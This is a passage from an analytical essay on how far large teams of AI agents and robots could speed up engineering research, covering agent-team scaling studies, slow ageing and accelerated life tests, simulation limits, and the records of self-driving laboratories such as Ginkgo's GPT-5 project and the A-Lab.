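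The table also shows that right answers are hard to recognise. With eight attempts, majority voting gained only seven percentage points, while an agent that examined and combined the attempts gained 22. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading agents on search, coding, reasoning and using software tools. Extra attempts didn't consistently help, because the agents often couldn't pick out the good ones. Engineers can do this more easily, since a test rig can show which of eight impellers is the most efficient.

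### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Early teams of language models stopped improving after the first few agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes several studies in which performance levelled off or peaked at three to five agents. In one of these studies, simple voting brought modest gains up to 40 agents.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so each member could do less. On financial analysis, which divides easily, teams with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On tasks whose steps had to be done in order, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Because the total budget was fixed, these results show the effect of splitting up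 work, but not the benefit of the extra labor that a million robots would add.

Anthropic compared teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 Claude Opus 5.5 agents, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. The biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

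Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Understanding AI reports. This is similar to economists' estimates for people. If that range held for much larger teams, a thousand times as many agents would work 32 to 126 times as fast.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. If Ord's range applied to them, one agent working alone would have needed between one and six years, compared with the roughly 100 years of agent time the team used. OpenAI hasn't tested this estimate. Noam Brown, who works on OpenAI's multi-agent research, said that a thousand agents might have done nearly as well. He gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit and attributed most of the result to the model itself.

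Teams may sometimes produce better results as well as save time. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time, and that the single agent could not complete one task at all. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. Much engineering also consists of such tasks, although each check may take days.

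*AIRA_2* (2026) presents a formula for how well a system of AI research agents performs with *N* agents and *t* hours:

score = 100*g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = α log(γ*t* + 1) log(β*N* + 1)

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the results and are unrelated to the growth model. Once *N* is large, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount to *g*, so the gains shrink faster than they would with any fixed λ. With no time, the score is zero however many agents there are. The formula levels off at 100 by design, so some of the flattening comes from the scoring scale and isn't evidence of how much more a team might discover.

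Naam concludes from results like these that adding agents mainly speeds up work and helps much less with harder problems. He also notes that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Treating the extra tokens as extra researchers would imply a λ of about 0.1. But experiments also need computing power, and researchers use tokens for many other jobs, so the figure may reflect a shortage of computing power as much as duplicated work.

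### How separable improvements are

Trammell proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem and the same fixed time, then measure how far each group got. Fixing the time helps separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of later improvements. He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

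Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest. Their best result took 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042, while the human record was 2,600. The choice of model mattered, but neither experiment tested the effect of adding agents.

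Another approach, which Trammell suggests in the paper behind his essay, is to check whether past improvements depended on one another. If they didn't, researchers could have found them all at the same time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small model over two days. About 20 of the changes worked and could be added together, which cut the training time by about 11%. Doing 700 five-minute runs one after another takes 58 hours, but 700 machines could have done them all in five minutes.

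That is an upper limit, because the agent could use early results to choose later changes. Even so, the 20 changes resemble the pump choices that don't interact, which engineers can settle in a single round. This kind of fine-tuning seems to divide very well, but it provides little evidence about larger advances that make new ideas possible.

### From software to workshops

More researchers help only if their work is usable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Agents do worse on longer projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day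 and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. A thousand copies with the same habits might drop the same ideas, though the superintelligent copies in *AI 2027* presumably wouldn't.

There is also evidence that limits on teamwork aren't yet holding AI research back. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work and saw no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic did not publish the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. Trammell's ceiling could still be well above this level, since a doubling of speed is far from a thousandfold increase in researchers. Brown thinks that running more experiments in parallel might make AI research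 three times as fast, but he doesn't expect a hundredfold gain soon.

Physical projects give large teams fewer results to study. An agent training a small language model gets a new result every five minutes, while the pump project gets eight every two weeks. A thousand copies studying the same eight results would soon repeat one another's work. They would be far more useful spread over a thousand different projects. λ might then be close to 1, because copies working on batteries don't duplicate the work of copies designing pumps.

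For a single project, the exact value of λ may matter little. Thinking takes up only a fifth of the 30-day seal trial, so a thousand times as many researchers would make the whole trial 1.25 times as fast if λ is 0.75 and 1.24 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The extra copies might save more time by making whole rounds unnecessary, but none of the experiments with AI teams measured that.

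## Tests that take time, and ways to need less of it

A round of experiments lasts at least as long as its slowest test. In the seal trial, the pump runs for 12 days, which is long enough to show whether a new seal leaks early, but not whether it will last for years, as customers want. Robots can set up the trial and AI copies can study the results, but neither makes the rubber age faster.

### Why some tests take years

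A load far too small to break metal at once can still break it if applied and removed enough times. Each cycle lengthens a tiny crack, a process called fatigue. Engineers test for it by repeatedly pulling on metal samples, typically 10 to 50 times a second (Escobar and Meeker 2006, *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*). At 50 times a second, a million cycles take about five and a half hours and a hundred million take about 23 days.

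Creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load, takes much longer to test. Designers of boilers and turbines need to know how much stress a steel can bear for years without breaking. American design rules normally require this figure for 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years, according to the *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020), which describes a Japanese testing project. The table compares these times with those in two other examples from Escobar and Meeker.

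| Process | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 100 million cycles at 50 a second | About 20 days |
| Creep | Strength of boiler steel over 100,000 hours | 11.4 years |
| Wear | Median life of a washing-machine bearing at eight loads a week | 12 years |
| Ageing in service | Planned life of a communications satellite's parts | 10 to 15 years |

Many other tests are slow because they depend on a chemical or biological change. Concrete and glue take time to harden, and pipes corrode slowly. A battery loses capacity even when unused, so charging it more often tests only part of its ageing. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of place, and the damage builds up with the total dose. Plant breeders have to wait for one generation to set seed before they can grow the next. Doctors testing whether a drug prevents a slow disease have to wait until untreated patients would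 have fallen ill.

The Japanese creep project shows that extra equipment does little to shorten such waits. It began in 1966 and at one time had more than 1,000 testing machines, which let it test many steels at once but didn't make any single test faster. One test started on 19 June 1969 and was still running more than 41 years later. In February 2011, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, which ran the test, expected it to reach 14,853 days and break the world record set by a test that the German company Siemens stopped in 2000 (NIMS, 2011).

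### What large numbers can show

Large numbers help most with failures that are equally likely at any age, like the pump that jams on a piece of grit. If such failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* unit-hours is e^(−λ*T*). A unit-hour is one unit running for one hour, so a thousand pumps running for three hours add up to 3,000. The chance of no failures falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. If a test ends without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that:

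λ < 3 / *T*

To show that a pump fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million pump-hours of running without a failure. A single pump would take more than 340 years to run that long. If each of the 600,000 robots in the base case tested one pump, they would finish in five hours.

Chip makers use the same statistics on a smaller scale. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023), a presentation by a NASA engineer, describes a standard test that runs 231 chips for 1,000 hours each. If none fails, the makers can be 95% confident that a chip fails, on average, less than once in about 77,000 hours under the test conditions. Testing 600,000 chips for the same time, again with no failures, would support a figure of 200 million hours.

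Chen warns that this calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Many products instead follow a "bathtub curve". Failures are common at first because some units have defects, then settle at a low, steady rate, and finally rise again as parts wear out. The calculation applies to the flat middle of the curve. It is also safe, though pessimistic, while the failure rate is falling.

But the formula can be badly wrong for parts that wear out. Suppose seals last five years on average, with a standard deviation of six months, and fail only by wearing out. If engineers run 600,000 seals for a year, they will almost certainly see no failures. They would conclude from the formula that a seal fails less than once in 200,000 years, although nearly all of these seals will fail within the next five years or so.

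Testing more seals makes the first failure come sooner, because a larger group contains more unusually weak ones. The first failure comes after about 4.2 years on average with ten seals, and about 2.6 years with 600,000. Testing 60,000 times as many seals therefore shortens the wait by only a factor of 1.6. The weakest seal may also have a defect that makes its lifetime a poor guide to the others'.

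One argument from online debates about superintelligence is that this problem gets worse as products improve. Engineers soon find the faults that break a pump in its first hour. Once they fix those, the remaining faults take weeks to appear, and later ones take years. Suppose the first version of a pump lasts a week, each new version lasts twice as long as the one before, and engineers must run each one to failure to learn what to fix next. Testing ten versions would take 1,023 weeks, or almost 20 years, and the tenth would take about half of that time.

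If the failures were random, engineers could keep each test to a week by doubling the number of pumps with every version. They would need 512 times as many pumps for the tenth version as for the first, which would be easy for a large robot workforce. If the pumps failed from wear instead, adding more of them would save much less time.

### Ageing a product faster

An accelerated life test ages a product faster than normal use does. The simplest way is to use the product more often. The washing-machine bearing in the table lasts 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week it lasts about ten months, if it can still take the same number of loads.

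This works for machines that usually stand idle. A pump that already runs day and night has no idle time to remove, although engineers might be able to run it faster. Escobar and Meeker also give cases where more frequent use changes the result. A toaster has to cool between slices, or the test will measure the effects of overheating. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate their life in an office that makes few copies.

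Engineers can also raise the stress on a product through heat, voltage, humidity or pressure. Heat is a common choice because it speeds up chemical reactions. The Arrhenius equation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found from experiments in the late 1800s, describes how much:

rate = *A* × e^(−*E*/(*kT*))

Here *T* is the absolute temperature in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *A* is a constant for the reaction. *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy that molecules need before they can react. Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the stress acceleration factor, which is how many times faster the product ages in the test:

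*F* = e^((*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test))

Suppose a chip normally runs at 55 °C, engineers test it at 125 °C, and the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts. The temperatures are about 328 and 398 kelvin, and 1/*k* is 11,605 kelvin per electronvolt, so *F* is about 78. A 1,000-hour test, which takes six weeks, then represents almost nine years of use. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses these temperatures and this activation energy to relate a 1,000-hour test to a ten-year life. According to Texas Instruments, another chip maker, most modern chips are tested for 300 hours at 150 °C. At the same activation energy, that test represents about as much ageing but takes less than two weeks.

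The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. Chen's example uses the same two temperatures but an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, which gives a factor of only 6.5. The same 1,000-hour test would then represent about nine months of use instead of nine years. Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but they still have to assume it stays the same down to the temperature of normal use.

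### When heat causes a different failure

According to a guide from the standards organisation ASTM, it is crucial that the same mechanism limits the product's life in the test and in use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six temperatures and two levels of electric current. In the harshest conditions, 130 °C and the higher current, the LEDs began to fail in a new way. When engineers included those results in their calculations, they got physically impossible estimates of how long the LEDs would last in normal use, so they had to leave the results out.

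That mistake was obvious because the answer was impossible, but a wrong answer can also look reasonable. Suppose a chip can fail in two ways. At 55 °C, its wiring would break after 20 years and its casing would crack after eight. The activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts for the wiring failure and 0.3 for the casing failure.

| Failure | Time at 55 °C | Acceleration factor | Time at 125 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
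| Wiring breaks | 20 years | 78 | 3 months |
| Casing cracks | 8 years | 6.5 | 15 months |

In the test, the wiring breaks first, after three months, and engineers might conclude that the chip lasts 20 years, when in use the casing would crack after eight years. Both failures follow the Arrhenius equation exactly, so better measurements of the wiring would not reveal the mistake.

The opposite mistake wastes work. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent heavily to remove a fault that appeared only under high stress and would never have occurred in normal use.

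The reliability specialist R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, considered an acceleration factor of 10 reasonable but thought that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". Chip makers routinely use factors well above 10, but they have long experience of how chips fail and can compare their predictions with the chips that customers return. A company testing an entirely new rubber would have neither that experience nor returned products to check, so Evans's limit seems a better guide for many of the new materials that superintelligent AI might invent.

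A test of a seal that wears out after five years would take six months if sped up by a factor of 10, and about 23 days if sped up by a factor of 78.

Robots could make accelerated tests more trustworthy by running more of them in milder conditions. In one electronics test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers wanted to know how long a device would last at 10 °C. None of the 30 devices tested at 10 °C failed, compared with 14 of 15 at 80 °C, so the engineers had to estimate the device's life at 10 °C from the hotter tests. With 100,000 devices at each temperature, they might have seen enough early failures at 10 °C to check that estimate directly.

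The choice of formula can matter just as much. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, engineers tested metal springs for up to five million cycles to predict when a tenth of the springs would break under a lighter load. One plausible formula gave 900 million cycles, and another gave 84 million. The data favoured the first but couldn't rule out the second. Testing more springs at lighter loads would narrow the range, but tests take longer as the load gets lighter.

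### Early signs of damage

Engineers can often measure damage long before a part fails. In Escobar and Meeker's example, an LED counts as failed when its light drops to 60% of its original brightness. None of the LEDs failed during the test, but the engineers measured how fast each one was dimming and calculated when it would reach 60%.

Measuring early wear with a sensitive enough instrument could save a great deal of time. If a seal loses thickness at a steady rate over five years, an instrument that can measure 1% of that loss could find the rate in 18 days. Better instruments can also detect damage that older ones miss. A gene sequencer, for example, might detect DNA damage from a drug years before any patient develops cancer.

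Some measurements destroy the sample. Engineers may have to cut a seal open, for example, to see how far cracks have spread inside it. Each seal then gives only one measurement, so following the damage over time takes many identical seals. Robots would be very useful here because they could make thousands of seals and cut up a few hundred every day.

But damage may not build up steadily. Suppose the damage to a seal grows with the cube of time. After a tenth of its life, the seal would have only a thousandth of the damage that makes it fail. Engineers who drew a straight line through that measurement would expect the seal to last 100 times as long as it does.

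The *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* compares the long-term strength of three steels with what engineers might have predicted from short tests. The prediction worked for one steel and was too high for the other two. Over years of heat and load, the fine particles that strengthen steel grow coarser and stop strengthening it. At high stress, some of the steels in the catalogue last over a thousand times as long as others, but most of that difference disappears after a very long time at low stress. A short test can therefore favour a steel whose advantage will not last.

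Engineers can rely on an early sign of failure only after somebody has compared it with real failures. The first comparison may take as long as the test the sign is meant to replace. After that, engineers can use the sign on every similar material, so starting slow tests early can save time on many later projects.

### Smaller samples

Some processes finish sooner in smaller test pieces. The time water takes to soak through rubber grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so a seal a tenth as thick would soak through in about a hundredth of the time, or about four days instead of a year. The time heat takes to spread through a solid grows in the same way.

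Smaller samples save steel and space in creep tests, but they don't make the tests shorter. Before the Japanese project began, its engineers checked whether a sample's diameter affected how long it took to break, and found little effect in tests of up to 30,000 hours.

Small samples can also make a material look too strong. A large part has more places where a crack can start, and it breaks at the weakest of them. So when engineers test small metal samples for jet engine discs, they use a model to calculate how long a whole disc will last. The samples are cheap and easy to test in large numbers, but the calculation depends on the model being accurate.

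### Releasing a product before the tests finish

A manufacturer can start selling a product before testing is finished, as long as the test units age ahead of the ones customers use.

Suppose a pump maker starts ageing seals six months before it sells the first pump, and the seals wear out after five years. At normal speed, the test seals fail six months before the first customer's seal, which leaves little time to replace the seals in every pump. If the test ages the seals twice as fast, they fail two years after sales begin, and the maker has three years to design a better seal and fit it. Doubling the speed is also much easier to justify than speeding up ageing by a factor of 78.

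Japan did something similar with its power stations. In the 1960s, companies built many of them with foreign technology and used stress limits based on American rules. Japan didn't have enough long-term data on its own steel to check those limits, so the creep project began testing while the plants were being built. It published its first results for each steel after more than 10,000 hours and revised them as the tests went on. Engineers have since used the data to review the stress limits for some steels and to judge how much longer ageing plants can run.

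This approach could greatly reduce the delay that ageing tests cause in a world like that of *AI 2027*. If designs improve every few months, owners may replace a robot before it wears out, and a robot that will be scrapped after a year doesn't need a five-year test. The approach is much riskier when a failure could kill people or when nobody can reach the part to replace it. A satellite maker may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years, and repair crews can't easily reach the satellite if the tests later find a fault.

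### Simulation in place of tests

Simulation has already replaced some physical tests at car makers and elsewhere. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and it relies largely on simulations and smaller experiments to check that its weapons still work.

Those simulations draw on more than a thousand earlier nuclear tests. Most engineering simulations need measurements too, because they include numbers that nobody can calculate accurately from basic physics, such as how fast a particular rubber wears against a particular metal. Simulations also include only the causes of failure their designers thought of. A pump simulation that leaves out sand won't show that sand ruins the seal, however many times it is run.

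Small differences between batches of a material can change how long it lasts. The *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* gives results for several batches of one type of carbon steel. Every batch met the official limits on composition, yet some lasted about ten times as long as others under the same conditions. Researchers later linked the difference to the amount of molybdenum in each batch, and calculations of how the atoms pair up supported this explanation. A simulation based only on the official specification could have been wrong about a batch's lifetime by a factor of ten.

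Superintelligent AI is unlikely to avoid these problems by simulating every atom. Such a simulation usually has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because atoms vibrate so quickly. One second of a seal's life would take a million billion steps. A computer completing a million steps per second would need more than 30 years, so testing the real seal would be far quicker.

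A simpler model can be much faster. One that updates the wear on a seal once for every hour of use needs only about 44,000 steps to cover five years, which a computer might finish in under a minute. But this model works only if someone has measured how much the seal wears in an hour under each set of conditions. Simulations of ageing are often fast because they use measurements in place of most of the physics.

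More computers may not speed up the detailed simulation much either. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some calculations are inherently serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. They count a problem as parallel if it can be solved in a number of successive steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of the size. They call all other problems inherently serial.

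One example is predicting where a group of moving particles will be at a later time. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another could, in principle, carry out any computation. A general shortcut for predicting where the balls will be would therefore be a shortcut for any computation. Most computer scientists believe no such shortcut exists, though nobody has proved it.

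This argument is weaker for engineering than it might seem. Liu and colleagues point out that it applies to the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may handle most practical ones. An approximate answer may also be good enough. A pump designer needs to know how much water comes out, not where every molecule goes. The argument also doesn't limit how fast each step can be, so faster processors would still help where more processors would not. And with more computers, engineers could simulate thousands of different seals at once, even if each simulation took as long as before.

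### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the book's online supplement, replies to the objection that such an AI would have to wait for experiments as people do.

The reply accepts that, as Amdahl's law implies, even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But the supplement argues that thinking and experiments can partly replace each other, so a fast enough thinker would put its effort into avoiding slow tests. The supplement lists six ways to do this, and the table applies each to a new seal that has to last five years.

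| Way to avoid a slow test | Example for the seal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the answer from existing observations | Study old records of similar rubbers | The new rubber ages differently |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Run the seal in hot water | Heat causes a different failure |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | Run thousands of seals for a week | They all miss damage that starts later |
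| Run several tests in one and untangle the results | Vary heat, grit and pressure together | Two causes leave the same kind of damage |
| Build devices that do experiments faster | Build rigs that change seals by themselves | The rubber ages no faster |
| Build something that works whichever guess is right | Fit three different seals | Something unexpected destroys all three |

The third method works only if the quick tests make largely independent errors. The same is true of combining estimates from many AI copies. If a seal starts to crack only in its third year, a hundred one-week tests will all tend to miss it. This happened with the steels that looked strong in short creep tests.

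The fifth method can be far more powerful in biology than in the seal example. The supplement gives the hypothetical example of sending a laboratory one order for a bacterium that makes every drug an AI would test, instead of ordering each drug separately. This would save a lot of handling and delivery time, but a slow disease would still take just as long to respond to the drugs.

### The historical examples

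The supplement's main historical example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed the prediction during a solar eclipse in May 1919. According to the supplement, the eight-year wait for this test didn't hold up science, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. It explained a small oddity in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory could not.

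The dates are more complicated, but they partly support the argument. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The eight years are right only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much starlight would bend. That prediction was half the correct amount, and he corrected it by improving the theory before anyone had measured the bending.

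Einstein could do this because astronomers had already spent decades measuring Mercury's orbit. He also needed only a few equations, which apply to every star and planet. No equally simple law predicts how a new rubber will age in dirty water, and there may be no old measurements of it. The example supports the claim that better thinking can get more out of existing data, but it is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has ever observed.

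In an example closer to engineering, the supplement says that the designers of GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't, so that the system would work either way. This was possible because the designers knew exactly what they were unsure about. A pump maker can't fit a second seal to resist a cleaning chemical if it doesn't know that the chemical will attack the first.

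The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, is an example of faster work rather than less work. The supplement reports that the project was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the first 11.

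This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they find it, and superintelligent AI might remove it much sooner. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, could read many pieces of DNA at the same time, and didn't have to wait for anything to age. Even with the faster methods, the whole project finished only about 1.15 times as fast as planned.

Space probes are the supplement's best example of engineering with unknown faults. Software developers can test a program cheaply, so they often release it early and fix what breaks. A space probe is too expensive for that, so engineers spend a long time getting it right and include instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet. This shows that people can manage with fewer trials when trials are expensive, but they can do so partly because they test components on the ground, use accelerated tests where they can,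 and learn from earlier missions.

The creep data are another example, and they support both sides. Years after the tests, a researcher named Abe compared steels that had met the same specification but lasted for very different lengths of time. For several of them, he traced the difference to small amounts of nitrogen or boron, or to the size of the metal's grains. A superintelligent AI with the same records might have found these causes in an afternoon, and perhaps others that people have missed. It could then have predicted how a new batch would behave without another ten-year test. But it would still have needed the first set of long tests, or some other way to learn what happens inside steel after years under load.

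For ageing tests, better thinking might therefore help most by showing which shortcuts engineers can trust. If AI copies understood a rubber's chemistry well enough to justify an acceleration factor of 78 instead of 10, they would cut a five-year test from six months to 23 days without any extra robots. In a project with five rounds of such tests, this would save more than two years. Robots could still help check that chemistry by ageing thousands of seals at different temperatures and cutting them open during the test.

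## What automated laboratories and mass testing have achieved

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out, already work on real problems in chemistry, biology and materials science. They have only a handful of machines, not millions, and their software is far weaker than the AI in the forecasts. But along with some much older mass-testing campaigns, they provide the nearest evidence of how a sharp rise in the number of trials affects a project.

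### How many experiments software can save

Researchers usually rate these laboratories by how many experiments they avoid. The laboratory acceleration factor is the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. In a simulation based on real measurements of palladium films, software needed 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random tests, a factor of 100.

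*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 such factors from published work. The median was 6, and the lowest was 1.3. The table below groups the figures by the number of variables, such as temperatures or ingredient amounts, that the software could change.

| Variables | Published factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 25 |
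| 4 | 13 | 10 | 1.4 to 100 |
| 5 to 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 to 61 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 11.5 | 5 to 37.5 |

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables, because random tests cover a large space too sparsely. But the factors for projects with four variables span almost the whole range, so the number of variables is a poor guide to what any one laboratory will save.

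Only seven of the 33 factors come from two real series of experiments. For the others, researchers replayed old data or used a computer model in place of the laboratory. Most also compared the software with random or evenly spaced tests, which few experienced engineers would choose. The software's advantage over people is smaller. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software ten. In a harder problem with ten variables, 50 chemists did better than the software over the first five experiments. The software overtook them by the fifteenth experiment and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists managed.

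One of the clearest cases is BEAR, a system that searched for the toughest version of a crossed barrel, a small structure with four adjustable dimensions. For comparison, its developers tested an even grid of 600 designs three times each, or 1,800 tests in all. BEAR found a tougher design with 18 times fewer experiments, or about 100. The gain in toughness was much more modest, with BEAR's best design about 1.2 times as tough as the grid's after equal numbers of experiments. In later work, the developers first gave the software results from a simulation of the structure, and it needed ten times fewer experiments than the same method without them.

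The factor of 18 measures how many fewer experiments BEAR needs, not how much sooner it would finish. A laboratory with 1,800 sets of equipment could test the whole grid in a single round, while BEAR, which learns from earlier results, would need 100 rounds if it ran its 100 tests one at a time. Software that reduces the number of experiments is most useful when experiments are scarce, and testing the whole grid may well be faster where robots make them plentiful.

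In published results, the software's lead over random testing usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 in total for a structure like the crossed barrel, and then shrinks. Adesiji and colleagues explain that the order of the tests stops mattering when the laboratory will cover most of the possibilities anyway.

### Nearly 30,000 mixtures in six rounds

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. In this method, technicians break open bacteria and mix the contents with DNA and a few dozen other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein that the DNA encodes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, designed the mixtures and Ginkgo's automated laboratory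 in Boston tested them.

Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The laboratory's machines added the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analyzed the results and designed the next round.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted ingredient solutions so that the machines could measure them out accurately |
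| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | – |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and the bacterial extract; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, fuller data and the best rival study |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | – |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Introduced a new way of grading GPT-5's designs |

The six rounds took six months. Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 mixtures, slightly more than the sum of the rounds. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 in the rival study. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

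OpenAI describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and says autonomous laboratories are meant to remove that bottleneck. In this project, the tests themselves took about 3% of the six months, since six incubations of 20 hours come to five days. Even allowing for plates waiting for machines, most of the cycle time must have gone on other things. The pace improved, with the last three rounds taking only two months.

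Human work probably caused some of the delay. People prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, wrote the machines' instructions and bought new chemicals. At first, the typical variation between results from copies of the same mixture was over 40%. Staff reduced it to 17% by testing the solutions by hand, diluting some and replacing others.

The biggest jump in performance came in round 4, when people had also changed the DNA, the extract, the software tools and the information available to GPT-5, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. No human scientists ran a parallel project in the same laboratory, so the results show the project's throughput but not how much faster it went than it would have with human scientists.

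Measurement also held the project back, because results in plates were a poor guide to results in tubes. The $422 figure comes from small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the plates and which staff tested by hand. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but 0.29 in a plate. Another mixture made 0.78 grams per litre in a plate, nearly three times as much, yet did worse than the winner in a tube. Running ten times as many plates would have made the laboratory better at finding mixtures that work in plates, but not necessarily in tubes.

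The best mixture for one protein may not suit others. When the team tried one of its top mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory method clearly showed six of them and a more sensitive method detected nine.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The best-known self-driving laboratory in materials science is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It makes solid materials by mixing powders, heating them in a furnace and identifying the product from how it scatters X-rays. In 2023 its developers announced that it had run for 17 days, carried out 21 experiments a day and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (Chemistry World, 2024).

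The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Their main objection was that the calculations used to choose the A-Lab's targets ignored disorder. The calculations assumed that each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in many solids two elements share the same positions at random. According to Palgrave, two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew. He also judged that the software analysed the X-ray patterns no better than a complete novice would.

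Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim was to find out what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later checked the patterns by hand and, in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science.

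*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the revised score as 36 out of 57 targets, and notes that this counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. So the A-Lab could make materials quickly and often got roughly what it aimed for, but it had no reliable way to tell whether it had discovered anything.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, recommend counting actions, valid experiments, progress and confirmed claims separately. For the A-Lab, the counts would include about 357 experiments, 36 confirmed products and, if the critics are right, no new materials. The paper also gives the example of the Perseverance rover on Mars, where better self-navigation raised the average daily driving distance about tenfold. This is a real improvement in driving, but it does not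 confirm any claims about the rocks.

Di Gianluca's team then ran its own test by hand. It chose 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so and melted the ingredients for each together in an electric arc. Only three formed a predicted structure and were new to science. A fourth formed an ordered structure that nobody had reported, but not the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and many others separated into mixtures of different materials.

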